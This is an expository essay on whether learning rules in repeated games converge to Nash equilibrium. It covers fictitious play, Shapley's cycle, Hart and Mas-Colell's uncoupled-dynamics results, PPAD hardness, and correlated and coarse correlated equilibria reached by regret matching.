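Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two players use fictitious play in a finite zero-sum game, the frequencies of their past actions converge to an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the same in 1996 for potential games. These are games in which a single function P of the joint action tracks everyone's incentives: when one player switches action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as P does. The battle of the sexes is a potential game, with these values of P:

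| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2 | 1 |
| **Football** | 0 | 2 |

If the column player is at the opera and the row player switches from Football to Opera, the row player's payoff rises from 0 to 2, and so does P. Players who take turns switching to better actions keep raising P. Because there are finitely many joint actions, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pure equilibrium.

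No-regret rules also work in two-player zero-sum games, provided we look at each player's average strategy over time. Suppose the row player has earned v per round on average with an average regret of 0.02, and the column player has an average regret of 0.03. Then no action earns the row player more than v + 0.02 against the column player's average strategy, and no action by the column player holds the row player's average strategy below v − 0.03. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 0.05 by switching. As the regrets shrink toward zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

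The players' current strategies need not follow. In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. The multiplicative weights rule with very small steps becomes the replicator dynamics, which here are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

Differentiating x(1 − x)y(1 − y) shows that it never changes. It equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium but 0.04 for players who start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, so they circle the equilibrium without getting closer. With larger steps they drift outwards, as happened in Garrido-Merchán's run on rock-paper-scissors. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which the time averages behave well although play itself diverges, cycles or is formally chaotic. It also lists remedies for zero-sum games. One is optimistic mirror descent, which uses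 the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, and its current strategies do converge.

### Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play fails in some games that are neither zero-sum nor potential games. Shapley published the classic example in 1964, and one version of it has these payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Centre** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
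| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and have an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose they are playing (Top, Left). The row player gets 1 and stays with Top. The column player keeps seeing Top and eventually switches to Right, the best response to it. Now the column player gets 1, and the row player, who keeps seeing Right, eventually switches to Bottom. Play moves on through (Bottom, Middle), (Centre, Middle) and (Centre, Left), then returns to (Top, Left).

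Each run between switches lasts longer than the one before, because the players have more history to outweigh. The ratio of successive run lengths approaches about 1.47, the real solution of r³ = r² + 1, so each trip round the cycle lasts about ten times as long as the previous one. The share of rounds in which a player has chosen any given action therefore never settles and keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

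One player or the other gets 1 in every round of the cycle, so each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, well above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

### What a player cannot know

Shapley's example concerns one rule, and later authors found similar failures for other rules that move towards higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, found a more general cause. They called a learning dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everybody's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of the others:

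dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

Nearly every learning rule meets this condition, since a player can often see what others do but rarely knows what they want. Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players try to increase their payoffs or are rational in any other way.

Their proof for games with finitely many actions uses three players with two actions each, A and B. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who matches gets 0. A player who mismatches gets 1 for having chosen B, or aᵢ for having chosen A, where aᵢ is a number close to 1. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses A. Player 3 is indifferent between the two actions when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, so in equilibrium

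x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy thus depends on player 3's payoffs, and the same is true around the circle. There are no other equilibria.

When all three numbers are 1, the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose the players' current strategies are (0.55, 0.5, 0.5). If a₃ were about 1.22 instead of 1, these strategies would be the equilibrium, and a rule that always converges would have to leave them unchanged, so player 1 would stay at 0.55. But player 1's adjustment does not depend on a₃, so player 1 also stays at 0.55 when a₃ is 1, even though player 1's equilibrium strategy is then 0.5.

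The argument applies to every small error and to each of the three players, so no player directly corrects their own mistakes. This prevents the convergence Hart and Mas-Colell required, in which small errors die out at an exponential rate. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j measures how fast player i's probability moves when player j's probability is slightly off. Its diagonal entries are all zero because no player directly corrects their own mistakes. Small errors die out at an exponential rate only if all the eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. But the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, which is zero, so some small errors do not die out at that rate.

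The games can be arbitrarily similar, since an error of 0.001 requires a value of a₃ very close to 1. Restricting a rule that fails in this way to a small neighbourhood of the original game therefore cannot fix it.

It does help to restrict the rule to a family of games in which a player's own payoffs reveal the others'. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled dynamics converge in these games, in two-player potential games, and in games solvable by deleting dominated strategies.

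They also compared their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's easy case, in which rational players who know their own payoffs and everyone's strategies must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled player has just this information, which is enough to stay at an equilibrium but not to find one.

### Memory, luck and time

The 2003 theorem covers deterministic rules that respond only to the current strategies. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2004; journal version 2006), Hart and Mas-Colell let players randomise and remember, and asked how much memory they would need.

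Remembering a single round isn't enough, even if the game has a pure equilibrium and the players only have to find that. Hart and Mas-Colell's example is equivalent to this game:

| | Z | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Z** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **X** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (Z, Z). In every cell at least one player is playing a best response, and that player must not move, because the other player might have payoffs that make this cell the only pure equilibrium. If neither player is at Z, at most one of them can move, so they cannot both reach Z in one step. If only one player is at Z, the other is playing a best response and does not move. So players who start in any other cell never reach (Z, Z).

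With two rounds of memory, players can follow a simple rule that reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Each player repeats their last action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response to the others'. Otherwise, they choose an action at random. Once the players happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever.

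Play may take a long time to reach equilibrium. If a game has N joint actions and one pure equilibrium, random play takes roughly N² rounds to land on that equilibrium twice in a row. That is about 90 rounds for two players with three actions each, a million for ten players with two actions each, and a trillion for twenty players with two actions each.

When the only equilibria are mixed, players can still reach an approximate one with a longer but finite memory. In the simplest version of the proof, they look for a stretch of play whose action frequencies form an approximate equilibrium, and then repeat it. For two players with three actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the proof's formula gives a stretch of 60 rounds. They can recognise this stretch only after repeating it once by chance, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁷.

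Dean Foster and Peyton Young's regret testing (2006) also searches at random, but its players need to see only their own payoffs. Each player picks a mixed strategy and uses it for a long block of rounds, occasionally trying out other actions. If, at the end of the block, some action earned more in its trials than the strategy did, by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one. Foster and Young proved that, with suitable settings, two players using this rule are near an equilibrium in almost every block. They do not stay there forever, because a run of bad luck in the trials eventually makes one of them redraw. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi later extended the method to more players and to permanent convergence in almost all games.

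Regret testing is also slow, because each random draw of probabilities takes an entire block of rounds and rarely succeeds. If each player has three actions and must come within 0.01 of the right probabilities for two of them, one player succeeds about once in 1,250 draws. Two players drawing together both succeed about once in 1.6 million tries, and four players all succeed about once in 2.4 trillion.

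Some of this slowness is unavoidable. In 2010, Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour counted how many bits players have to exchange, in the worst case, to find a Nash equilibrium when each of them starts out knowing only their own payoffs. The number grows exponentially with the number of players, whatever rule they use. (So does the size of each player's payoff table, which makes the result less damning for games with few players.)

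Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, survey work by Jeff Shamma and co-authors that uses memory differently. In these higher-order dynamics, players respond to where the others' strategies are heading as well as to where they are. Matching pennies shows why this helps. Let a and b be the small amounts by which the two players' probabilities differ from 1/2. The replicator equations become, approximately, da/dt = b and db/dt = −a, which describe a circle. Now let each player respond to the other's position plus γ times the other's speed, where γ is a positive number that here has nothing to do with discounting. Solving the two equations gives

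(1 + γ²) da/dt = b − γa and (1 + γ²) db/dt = −a − γb.

The new terms −γa and −γb pull both players back towards 1/2, so their strategies spiral inwards. Hart and Mas-Colell's argument rules out these self-corrections for players without memory.

Higher-order dynamics can converge to any isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, if play starts close enough to it. But one has to choose the dynamics to suit the equilibrium, and no single version works in every game. Ordinary no-regret learning does worse with mixed equilibria. Milionis and colleagues cite a proof that all "follow the regularised leader" rules, including multiplicative weights, are unstable at partly mixed equilibria in practically all games, so players using these rules may not reach such an equilibrium no matter how close to it they start.

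Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong's own results concern players who exchange quantum states. In one set of four games, a player without memory can never learn the right reply, but two classical bits of memory are enough. If the set has a game for every pure target state of a single quantum bit, no finite memory is enough.

### A loop of equilibria

The obstacles so far come from players' ignorance of one another. Milionis and colleagues asked what would happen without it. They allowed any deterministic rule that maps the current strategies to the next ones continuously, even if every player knows all the payoffs and the players move according to a common plan. Their example is a game from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

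| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is degenerate, meaning that coincidences among the payoffs give the players more best responses than usual. It has six pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each differs from the next in only one player's action, and every mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

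The set of all strategy pairs, by contrast, is a solid four-dimensional shape with no hole. If play flowed smoothly onto the loop from everywhere and only the loop remained in the long run, the flow would continuously shrink a solid shape into a ring. That is impossible for the same reason that one cannot press a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. So something besides the loop must remain in the long run. Milionis and colleagues made this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic tool for comparing the shape of an attracting set with the shape of the space around it.

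The meaning of "remain in the long run" determines what the theorem excludes. Milionis and colleagues used the chain recurrent set, which contains every point to which play can return with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges must be. They proved that in this game no dynamic has a chain recurrent set consisting of exactly the Nash equilibria.

This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that any dynamics must have starting points that do not end up at an equilibrium. If both players follow a rule of heading straight for one chosen equilibrium on the loop and stopping if they meet another on the way, every starting point leads to an equilibrium. But tiny nudges can move play along the loop, away from the chosen point, and then off the loop, after which the rule carries it back across the middle. Points in the middle are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria, and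 the rule fails the test. Whether that matters depends on how noisy play is, since players who keep making small errors could wander round indefinitely.

The result extends to approximate equilibria. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the set of ε-equilibria in this game is a thickened loop for every ε up to about 0.09, and the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. Until it closes, no dynamic has a chain recurrent set made up of all the ε-equilibria and nothing else. Slight changes to the payoffs don't remove the hole, so the approximate result holds for a whole region of games. Almost every game in that region is nondegenerate, and for nondegenerate games Milionis and colleagues also described a dynamic whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of exact equilibria.

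### Convergent rules that nobody can compute

That dynamic is again the trivial one of picking an equilibrium and going there. It is hardly a model of learning, since the players must know the equilibrium before they take the first step. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) therefore turned from topology to computation. They call a dynamic locally tractable if, at any point in any game, the next step can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game. The number of steps is not limited.

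They studied two families of convergent dynamics, the first of which includes the trivial rule. If that rule's steps were easy to compute, one could compute a single step from any starting point, extend it into a line, and search that line for an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues proved that searching a line is easy, so this procedure would quickly find an equilibrium of any game, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

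The second family uses all the equilibria. A nondegenerate game has an odd number of them, and parallel walls through every second one divide the space of strategies into regions. Play that starts on a wall moves to the equilibrium in that wall. Play that starts between two walls moves towards the equilibrium in that region, with an adjustment near the walls to keep the motion continuous. If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no walls and every step points straight at it. If it has several, a step from a randomly chosen point almost never points exactly at any of them. If all these steps were easy to compute, computing one from a random point would therefore be enough to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That question is NP-hard, so randomised algorithms could then quickly solve every problem in NP.

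These proofs cover two families, but Biggar and colleagues also have a more general result about dynamics with a Lyapunov function, a score that falls at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If both the steps and the score were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be a kind of local search, and two classes of problems that experts believe are different would be the same.

For dynamics without such a score, they have only a conjecture. Under this Impossibility Conjecture, if a locally tractable dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD, which would mean that a fast algorithm exists for finding equilibria. Each step of such a dynamic is easy to compute, but play might need exponentially many steps, so the dynamic does not obviously provide a fast algorithm. The usual way to prove the conjecture would be to query the dynamic at a modest number of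 points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues showed that this strategy fails if P and PPAD differ. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a well-known dynamic, which gives no new information, and afterwards produce a convergent dynamic that agrees with all the answers. They left the conjecture open and expected a proof to need new methods.

Like the theorem before it, the conjecture is about deterministic rules without memory. Regret testing is random and has memory, so the conjecture doesn't apply to it. Its steps are easy to compute, but the wait for equilibrium is long.

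### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

The class PPAD contains problems that always have a solution but may be hard to solve. The standard example is a network in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program lists the neighbours of any point. Given a point with an arrow going out and none coming in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point cannot run back into itself and so must end somewhere in a finite network. But if points have 100-bit names, the network can have 10³⁰ points, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster than following the path.

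In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two-player games. NP-completeness, the more familiar notion of hardness, does not suit the problem because every game has an equilibrium, which makes it trivial to decide whether one exists.

A computer can simulate all the players in a game. If a learning rule had easily computed steps and always came very close to equilibrium within a modest number of rounds, simulating it would be a fast way to solve every problem in PPAD. So unless P = PPAD, any deterministic rule with easily computed steps needs an enormous number of rounds to get that close in some games, however much the players remember or know about each other.

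"Very close" is important here. According to Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, the problem is PPAD-complete when the permitted error ε shrinks polynomially as the number of actions N grows. For a fixed ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a better method in 2003. Draw a random sample of actions from each player's equilibrium strategy. If the sample has about (log N)/ε² actions, then with high probability every action does nearly as well against the sample as against the full strategy, so the two samples form an approximate equilibrium. One can find such a pair by trying out all samples of that size, which takes time of the order of

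N^((log N)/ε²).

For constant ε, this grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method is impractical. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives samples of about 690 actions.

Whether one can do much better depends on two assumptions, and in 2026 OpenAI announced results that bear on both. The first is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein proposed in 2016. It is about circuits whose nodes hold numbers between 0 and 1. Each gate requires its output to be roughly the sum, difference or some other simple function of its inputs, and the wires may form loops, so one cannot compute the values in order. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) proved that satisfying every gate is PPAD-complete for any constant error below 1/6 and easy from 1/6 upwards.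 The conjecture is that the problem stays hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it formally.

Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, report that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture in its stronger original form. In that form, the conjecture is that when a PPAD problem is translated into such a circuit, the circuit's size grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the problem's size.

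If the conjecture is true, it directly implies that in games with many players who each interact with only a few others, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave *most* of the players within a small constant of a best response. Approximating a Nash equilibrium therefore remains hard even if a few players may be far from a best response. The fraction of exceptions must be small, though. In the circuit problem, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a fast algorithm for the case in which more than a fifth of the gates may fail. Outside games, Panageas and colleagues showed that, if the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to find even roughly correct prices in a certain market for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms.

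This does not imply that finding approximate equilibria of two-player games is PPAD-hard for constant ε. If it were, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's method would solve every problem in PPAD in much less than exponential time. Showing that their method is close to the best possible requires the other assumption, "ETH for PPAD", that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. Rubinstein used it in 2016 to prove this for constant ε. Golowich used both assumptions to show that the exponent (log N)/ε² is essentially optimal when ε shrinks slowly as N grows. If OpenAI's proof of the first assumption is correct, Golowich's result needs only ETH for PPAD.

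ETH for PPAD may be false. It is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which satisfiability, the basic NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. In October, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported OpenAI's claim that its models had generated a proof that the original hypothesis is false. One can write Golowich's starting problem as a satisfiability problem of proportional size, so a fast enough algorithm for satisfiability would refute ETH for PPAD too. Refuting the original hypothesis is not quite enough, because the PPAD version allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent. The PPAD-completeness results do not depend on either hypothesis.

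### Does this make equilibrium the wrong target?

Milionis and colleagues end their paper with the words "Nash equilibria are not enough", and Biggar and colleagues think their results make the concept even less attractive. They would rather describe a game by the behaviour that a standard learning dynamic settles into.

The argument that learners should not aim at Nash equilibrium because no rule reaches it in every game depends on the premise that a good target must be reachable in every case. People don't accept that premise in other fields. For example, finding the shortest delivery route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but delivery companies still prefer shorter routes. Despite the hardness results, a researcher who knows the payoffs of a two-player game can also easily measure how far a failed learner is from equilibrium, which is a practical advantage of using it as a target.

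A defender can also reply that the games people care about may be easy ones. The hardness results all concern the worst case, and mathematicians built the three-player game, the loop of equilibria and the circuits to be difficult. Two-player zero-sum games, which include two-player poker, have equilibria that one can compute quickly when the payoff tables are of manageable size. Simple models of road traffic are potential games.

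This reply works for the families of games it names, but it does not extend far beyond them. Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies suggesting that learning is typically chaotic in complicated games, particularly those with many players. The games in those studies had random payoffs. Real games have more structure, but we would need evidence that the structure helps. Even in potential games, players can make exponentially many improving switches before play stops.

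How much these results matter depends on what the equilibrium is used for. They most weaken the economist's defence that players will eventually reach it. Nash's mass-action interpretation assumed that the shares of people choosing each action settle down, but Shapley's cycle shows that they may not under a reasonable learning rule. Anyone who predicts equilibrium play on these grounds needs evidence that learning settles in the particular game, such as the falling numbers in Nagel's groups.

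If one designer controls all the agents, they can share their payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem then does not apply, and the only remaining obstacle is computing an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME agents computed one before play began instead of searching for it during play.

Whether learning can reach an equilibrium is mostly irrelevant to a single agent among strangers, because even in a game as easy to solve as the battle of the sexes, the agent can know all the equilibria and still not know which one the other player will play.

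## What do learning agents settle into when it is not a Nash equilibrium?

Some critics hold that most stable patterns in real systems are not Nash equilibria. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) repeats this criticism, citing a 2008 thesis on how hard equilibria are to compute. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that a large system has found an equilibrium, but we can't infer from it how often real systems are in one. Measuring how often would be difficult because researchers rarely know the players' payoffs outside the laboratory. They can, however, work out what particular learning rules lead to, and several common rules lead to a looser kind of equilibrium.

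### The traffic light

Two drivers approach a crossing where a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. The driver who sees green drives on, expecting the other to stop, and the driver who sees red stops, expecting the other to drive on. Neither gains by disobeying the light, but no pair of independent mixed strategies describes what they do, because their actions depend on the same signal.

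Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to cover such cases. Imagine that a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution φ and privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody wants to depart from the recommendation after seeing it. For every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ φ(a, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

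where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates the idea with this version of Chicken:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and the players crash one time in nine. A traffic light that picks one player at random to dare prevents every crash but gives each player only 4.5 on average, because the players never both yield.

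Now let the mediator choose with equal probability among the three outcomes other than the crash. A player who is told to dare knows the other will yield, so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A player who is told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while daring would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives the two players a combined payoff as high as 10.

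The recommendations must be private. If a player told to yield knew the other would yield too, they would dare and get 7. The mediator can recommend mutual yielding up to half the time, and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which raises the average payoff to 5.25. If it recommended mutual yielding more often than that, a player told to yield would do better by daring.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find one quickly when the payoff table is of manageable size. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder because the probability of each joint action must be the product of the players' individual probabilities, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

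### Aumann's case for the concept

Few real games have a mediator. In his 1987 paper, Aumann argued that none is necessary, because whatever the players know can serve as their recommendations. He assumed that the players share a common prior over everything uncertain, including what each player will do, and that it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given their information. He proved that their actions then follow a correlated equilibrium.

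Whenever a player chooses action a, it does at least as well as b given what the player knows at the time. It therefore does at least as well as b on average over all the situations in which the player chooses a, which proves the condition above. Players don't need to know one another's conjectures here, whereas Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem about Nash equilibrium requires that they do.

The common prior is essential to this result. Aumann showed what can happen without it in a zero-sum game with these payoffs to the row player:

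| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing Top, and the column player can hold them to 1 by playing Left. But suppose both players avoid those actions, and each believes they will win the 9 two times out of three, whichever of their other two actions they choose. Each then expects to gain 3 from the other, so neither wants to switch to the safe action, from which they expect only 2. Both are rational given their beliefs, but at least one of them is badly wrong about how often they will win.

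Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality necessarily leads to correlated equilibrium. Chalkiadakis and colleagues object that there was probably never a moment when everybody held the same beliefs, including beliefs about their own future actions. That objection is strong for strangers who meet once, but players who have watched the same thousand rounds have much more in common, and learning rules can reach correlated equilibrium from that shared record without assuming anything about priors.

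### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule that they called regret matching. Suppose a player chose action j in the last round. For every other action k, the player works out how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had played k every time they played j:

D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, a₋ᵢ) − u(j, a₋ᵢ)],

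where t is the number of rounds so far and the sum runs over the rounds in which the player chose j. The player switches to k with probability D(j, k)/c if D(j, k) is positive, and otherwise repeats j. The constant c is large enough to leave some chance of repeating j.

Suppose two players have played ten rounds of Aumann's game of Chicken. Both yielded in six rounds, only the column player dared in one, only the row player dared in two, and both dared in one. The row player earned 6 × 6 + 2 = 38 in the seven rounds of yielding. Daring in those rounds would have earned 6 × 7 + 0 = 42. Averaged over all ten rounds, the difference of 4 gives D(Yield, Dare) = 0.4. With c = 15, a row player who has just yielded will dare next with probability 0.4/15 ≈ 0.027. A row player who has just dared has no regret, because the three rounds of daring earned 14 and yielding in them would also have earned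 14.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone uses this rule, the record of play converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. If φ is the share of past rounds in which each joint action occurred, the regret D(j, k) equals the sum in the definition of correlated equilibrium. The record therefore approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all these regrets shrink to zero. The difficult part of the proof is showing that they shrink.

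The players need to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a modified version that works even for players who see only their own actions and payoffs. This is consistent with their theorem that uncoupled dynamics cannot always find a Nash equilibrium, because the set of correlated equilibria is larger and easier to reach. The players' shared history also acts as a signal, so there is no reason to expect their actions to become independent.

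The tendency to repeat the last action matters too, because it breaks cycles in which two players who want to coordinate keep switching together.

The theorem applies to the whole history of play, but current behaviour may never settle. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, ran regret matching on matching pennies. The overall action frequencies approached equilibrium, but those within a moving window of 200 rounds remained unstable.

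### Two kinds of regret

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, is how much better a player would have done by playing one fixed action in every round. Regret matching uses a finer measure, internal regret, which is how much better the player would have done by replacing one action with another only in the rounds where they chose the first. A player with no internal regret also has no external regret, but the converse does not always hold.

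In Garrido-Merchán's rock-paper-scissors example, two players always show the same sign, and each sign comes up a third of the time. Every round is a tie, so both earn 0. Always showing any one sign would also have earned 0 on average, so neither player has any external regret. But a player who showed paper whenever they were about to show rock would gain 1 in a third of the rounds. With only two actions per player, external regret and regret over this kind of switch are the same.

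If all the players have vanishing external regret, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In this weaker concept, a player must decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing the recommendation. For every player i and every fixed action b,

Σ φ(a) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all joint actions a. The left side is the player's average external regret if φ is the record of play, so the result follows directly from the definition. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial first defined the concept in 1978, according to Young, in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*.

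Convergence can be quick. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) shows that if players with m actions each use smooth fictitious play, a randomised version of fictitious play, the record of play is within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to (log m)/ε². For comparable simple rules that reach correlated equilibrium, the guaranteed number of rounds grows polynomially with m.

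In Shapley's game, such a record can differ from a Nash equilibrium in both the pattern of play and the payoffs. Suppose the players visit the six cells of Shapley's cycle equally often. Each earns 1/2 on average, while any fixed action would earn only 1/3, which is also the Nash payoff. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it also meets the stricter condition for correlated equilibrium.

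### Is the coarse set too large?

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) points out that a coarse correlated equilibrium may put all its weight on strictly dominated actions, which always earn less than some alternative.

Players can have no external regret even when they play only strictly dominated actions. Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 if not. Each can also choose a or b, which count as A and B for matching but reduce that player's payoff by 0.1, so A is always better than a, and B than b. If they play (a, a) half the time and (b, b) the other half, each averages 0.9. A player who switched to always playing A or always playing B would match only half the time and average 0.5, so neither player has any external regret. Correlated equilibrium excludes this pattern because a player told to play a would do better by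 playing A.

The sets of coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are also large in most games, since both include any mixture of Nash equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, for example, a correlated equilibrium can give the row player anything from 2/3 to 2. So even if we know that play approaches such a set, we may not be able to predict much about what the players will do.

One reply is that real learning rules reach only part of the set. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) considers "mean-based" rules, which almost never choose an action whose past payoffs would have been clearly lower than another's. If two such learners converge, neither ends up using an action that is even weakly dominated against the actions the other still uses. In the example above, A would have earned 0.1 more than a in every past round, so a mean-based learner soon stops choosing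 a. But the result applies only if the learners converge, which they often don't.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe long-run play without requiring it to converge. Under a large class of no-regret rules, a player whose largest regret is ε chooses an action whose payoff is within ε of that of a best response to the other player's past frequencies of play. As regret vanishes, the rule behaves like fictitious play with shrinking errors. In two-player games, known results about continuous-time fictitious play therefore carry over to these rules. The learners reach Nash equilibria in potential games and in games solvable by deleting dominated strategies, and in Shapley's game their long-run behaviour follows that of fictitious play. The argument extends only partly to games with more players.

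Optimistic mirror descent has a sharper guarantee in two-player games. According to *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022), it either gets close to a Nash equilibrium or produces a record of play in which switching to any fixed action would have made a player worse off by a definite amount, as in the example from Shapley's game. Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't mean that these learners are doing badly.

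Young thought the coarse set might describe people's average behaviour in experiments, but knew of no systematic test.

### Taking the dynamic as the prediction

Another approach is to study where a particular learning process goes, rather than search for a set of distributions. Chain recurrent sets, which Milionis and colleagues used in their theorem, describe this in full generality. These sets can be very complicated, so *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler object that can be read directly from the payoff table.

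Draw a point for each combination of pure actions, and an arrow wherever one player can change action without losing by it. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that are all reachable from one another and that no arrow leaves. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. Here is a small game with two of them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
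| **B** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

From (A, A), the column player moves to B, then the row player moves to B, then the column player returns to A, and then the row player returns to A. These four combinations form one sink equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching to C from any of them. The other sink equilibrium is (C, C), which is also a Nash equilibrium. The game has two more Nash equilibria, both mixed, but neither is a sink.

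In 2023, Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames linked these cycles to the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning. They showed that every chain recurrent component of the dynamics that attracts nearby play and keeps it there contains at least one sink equilibrium.

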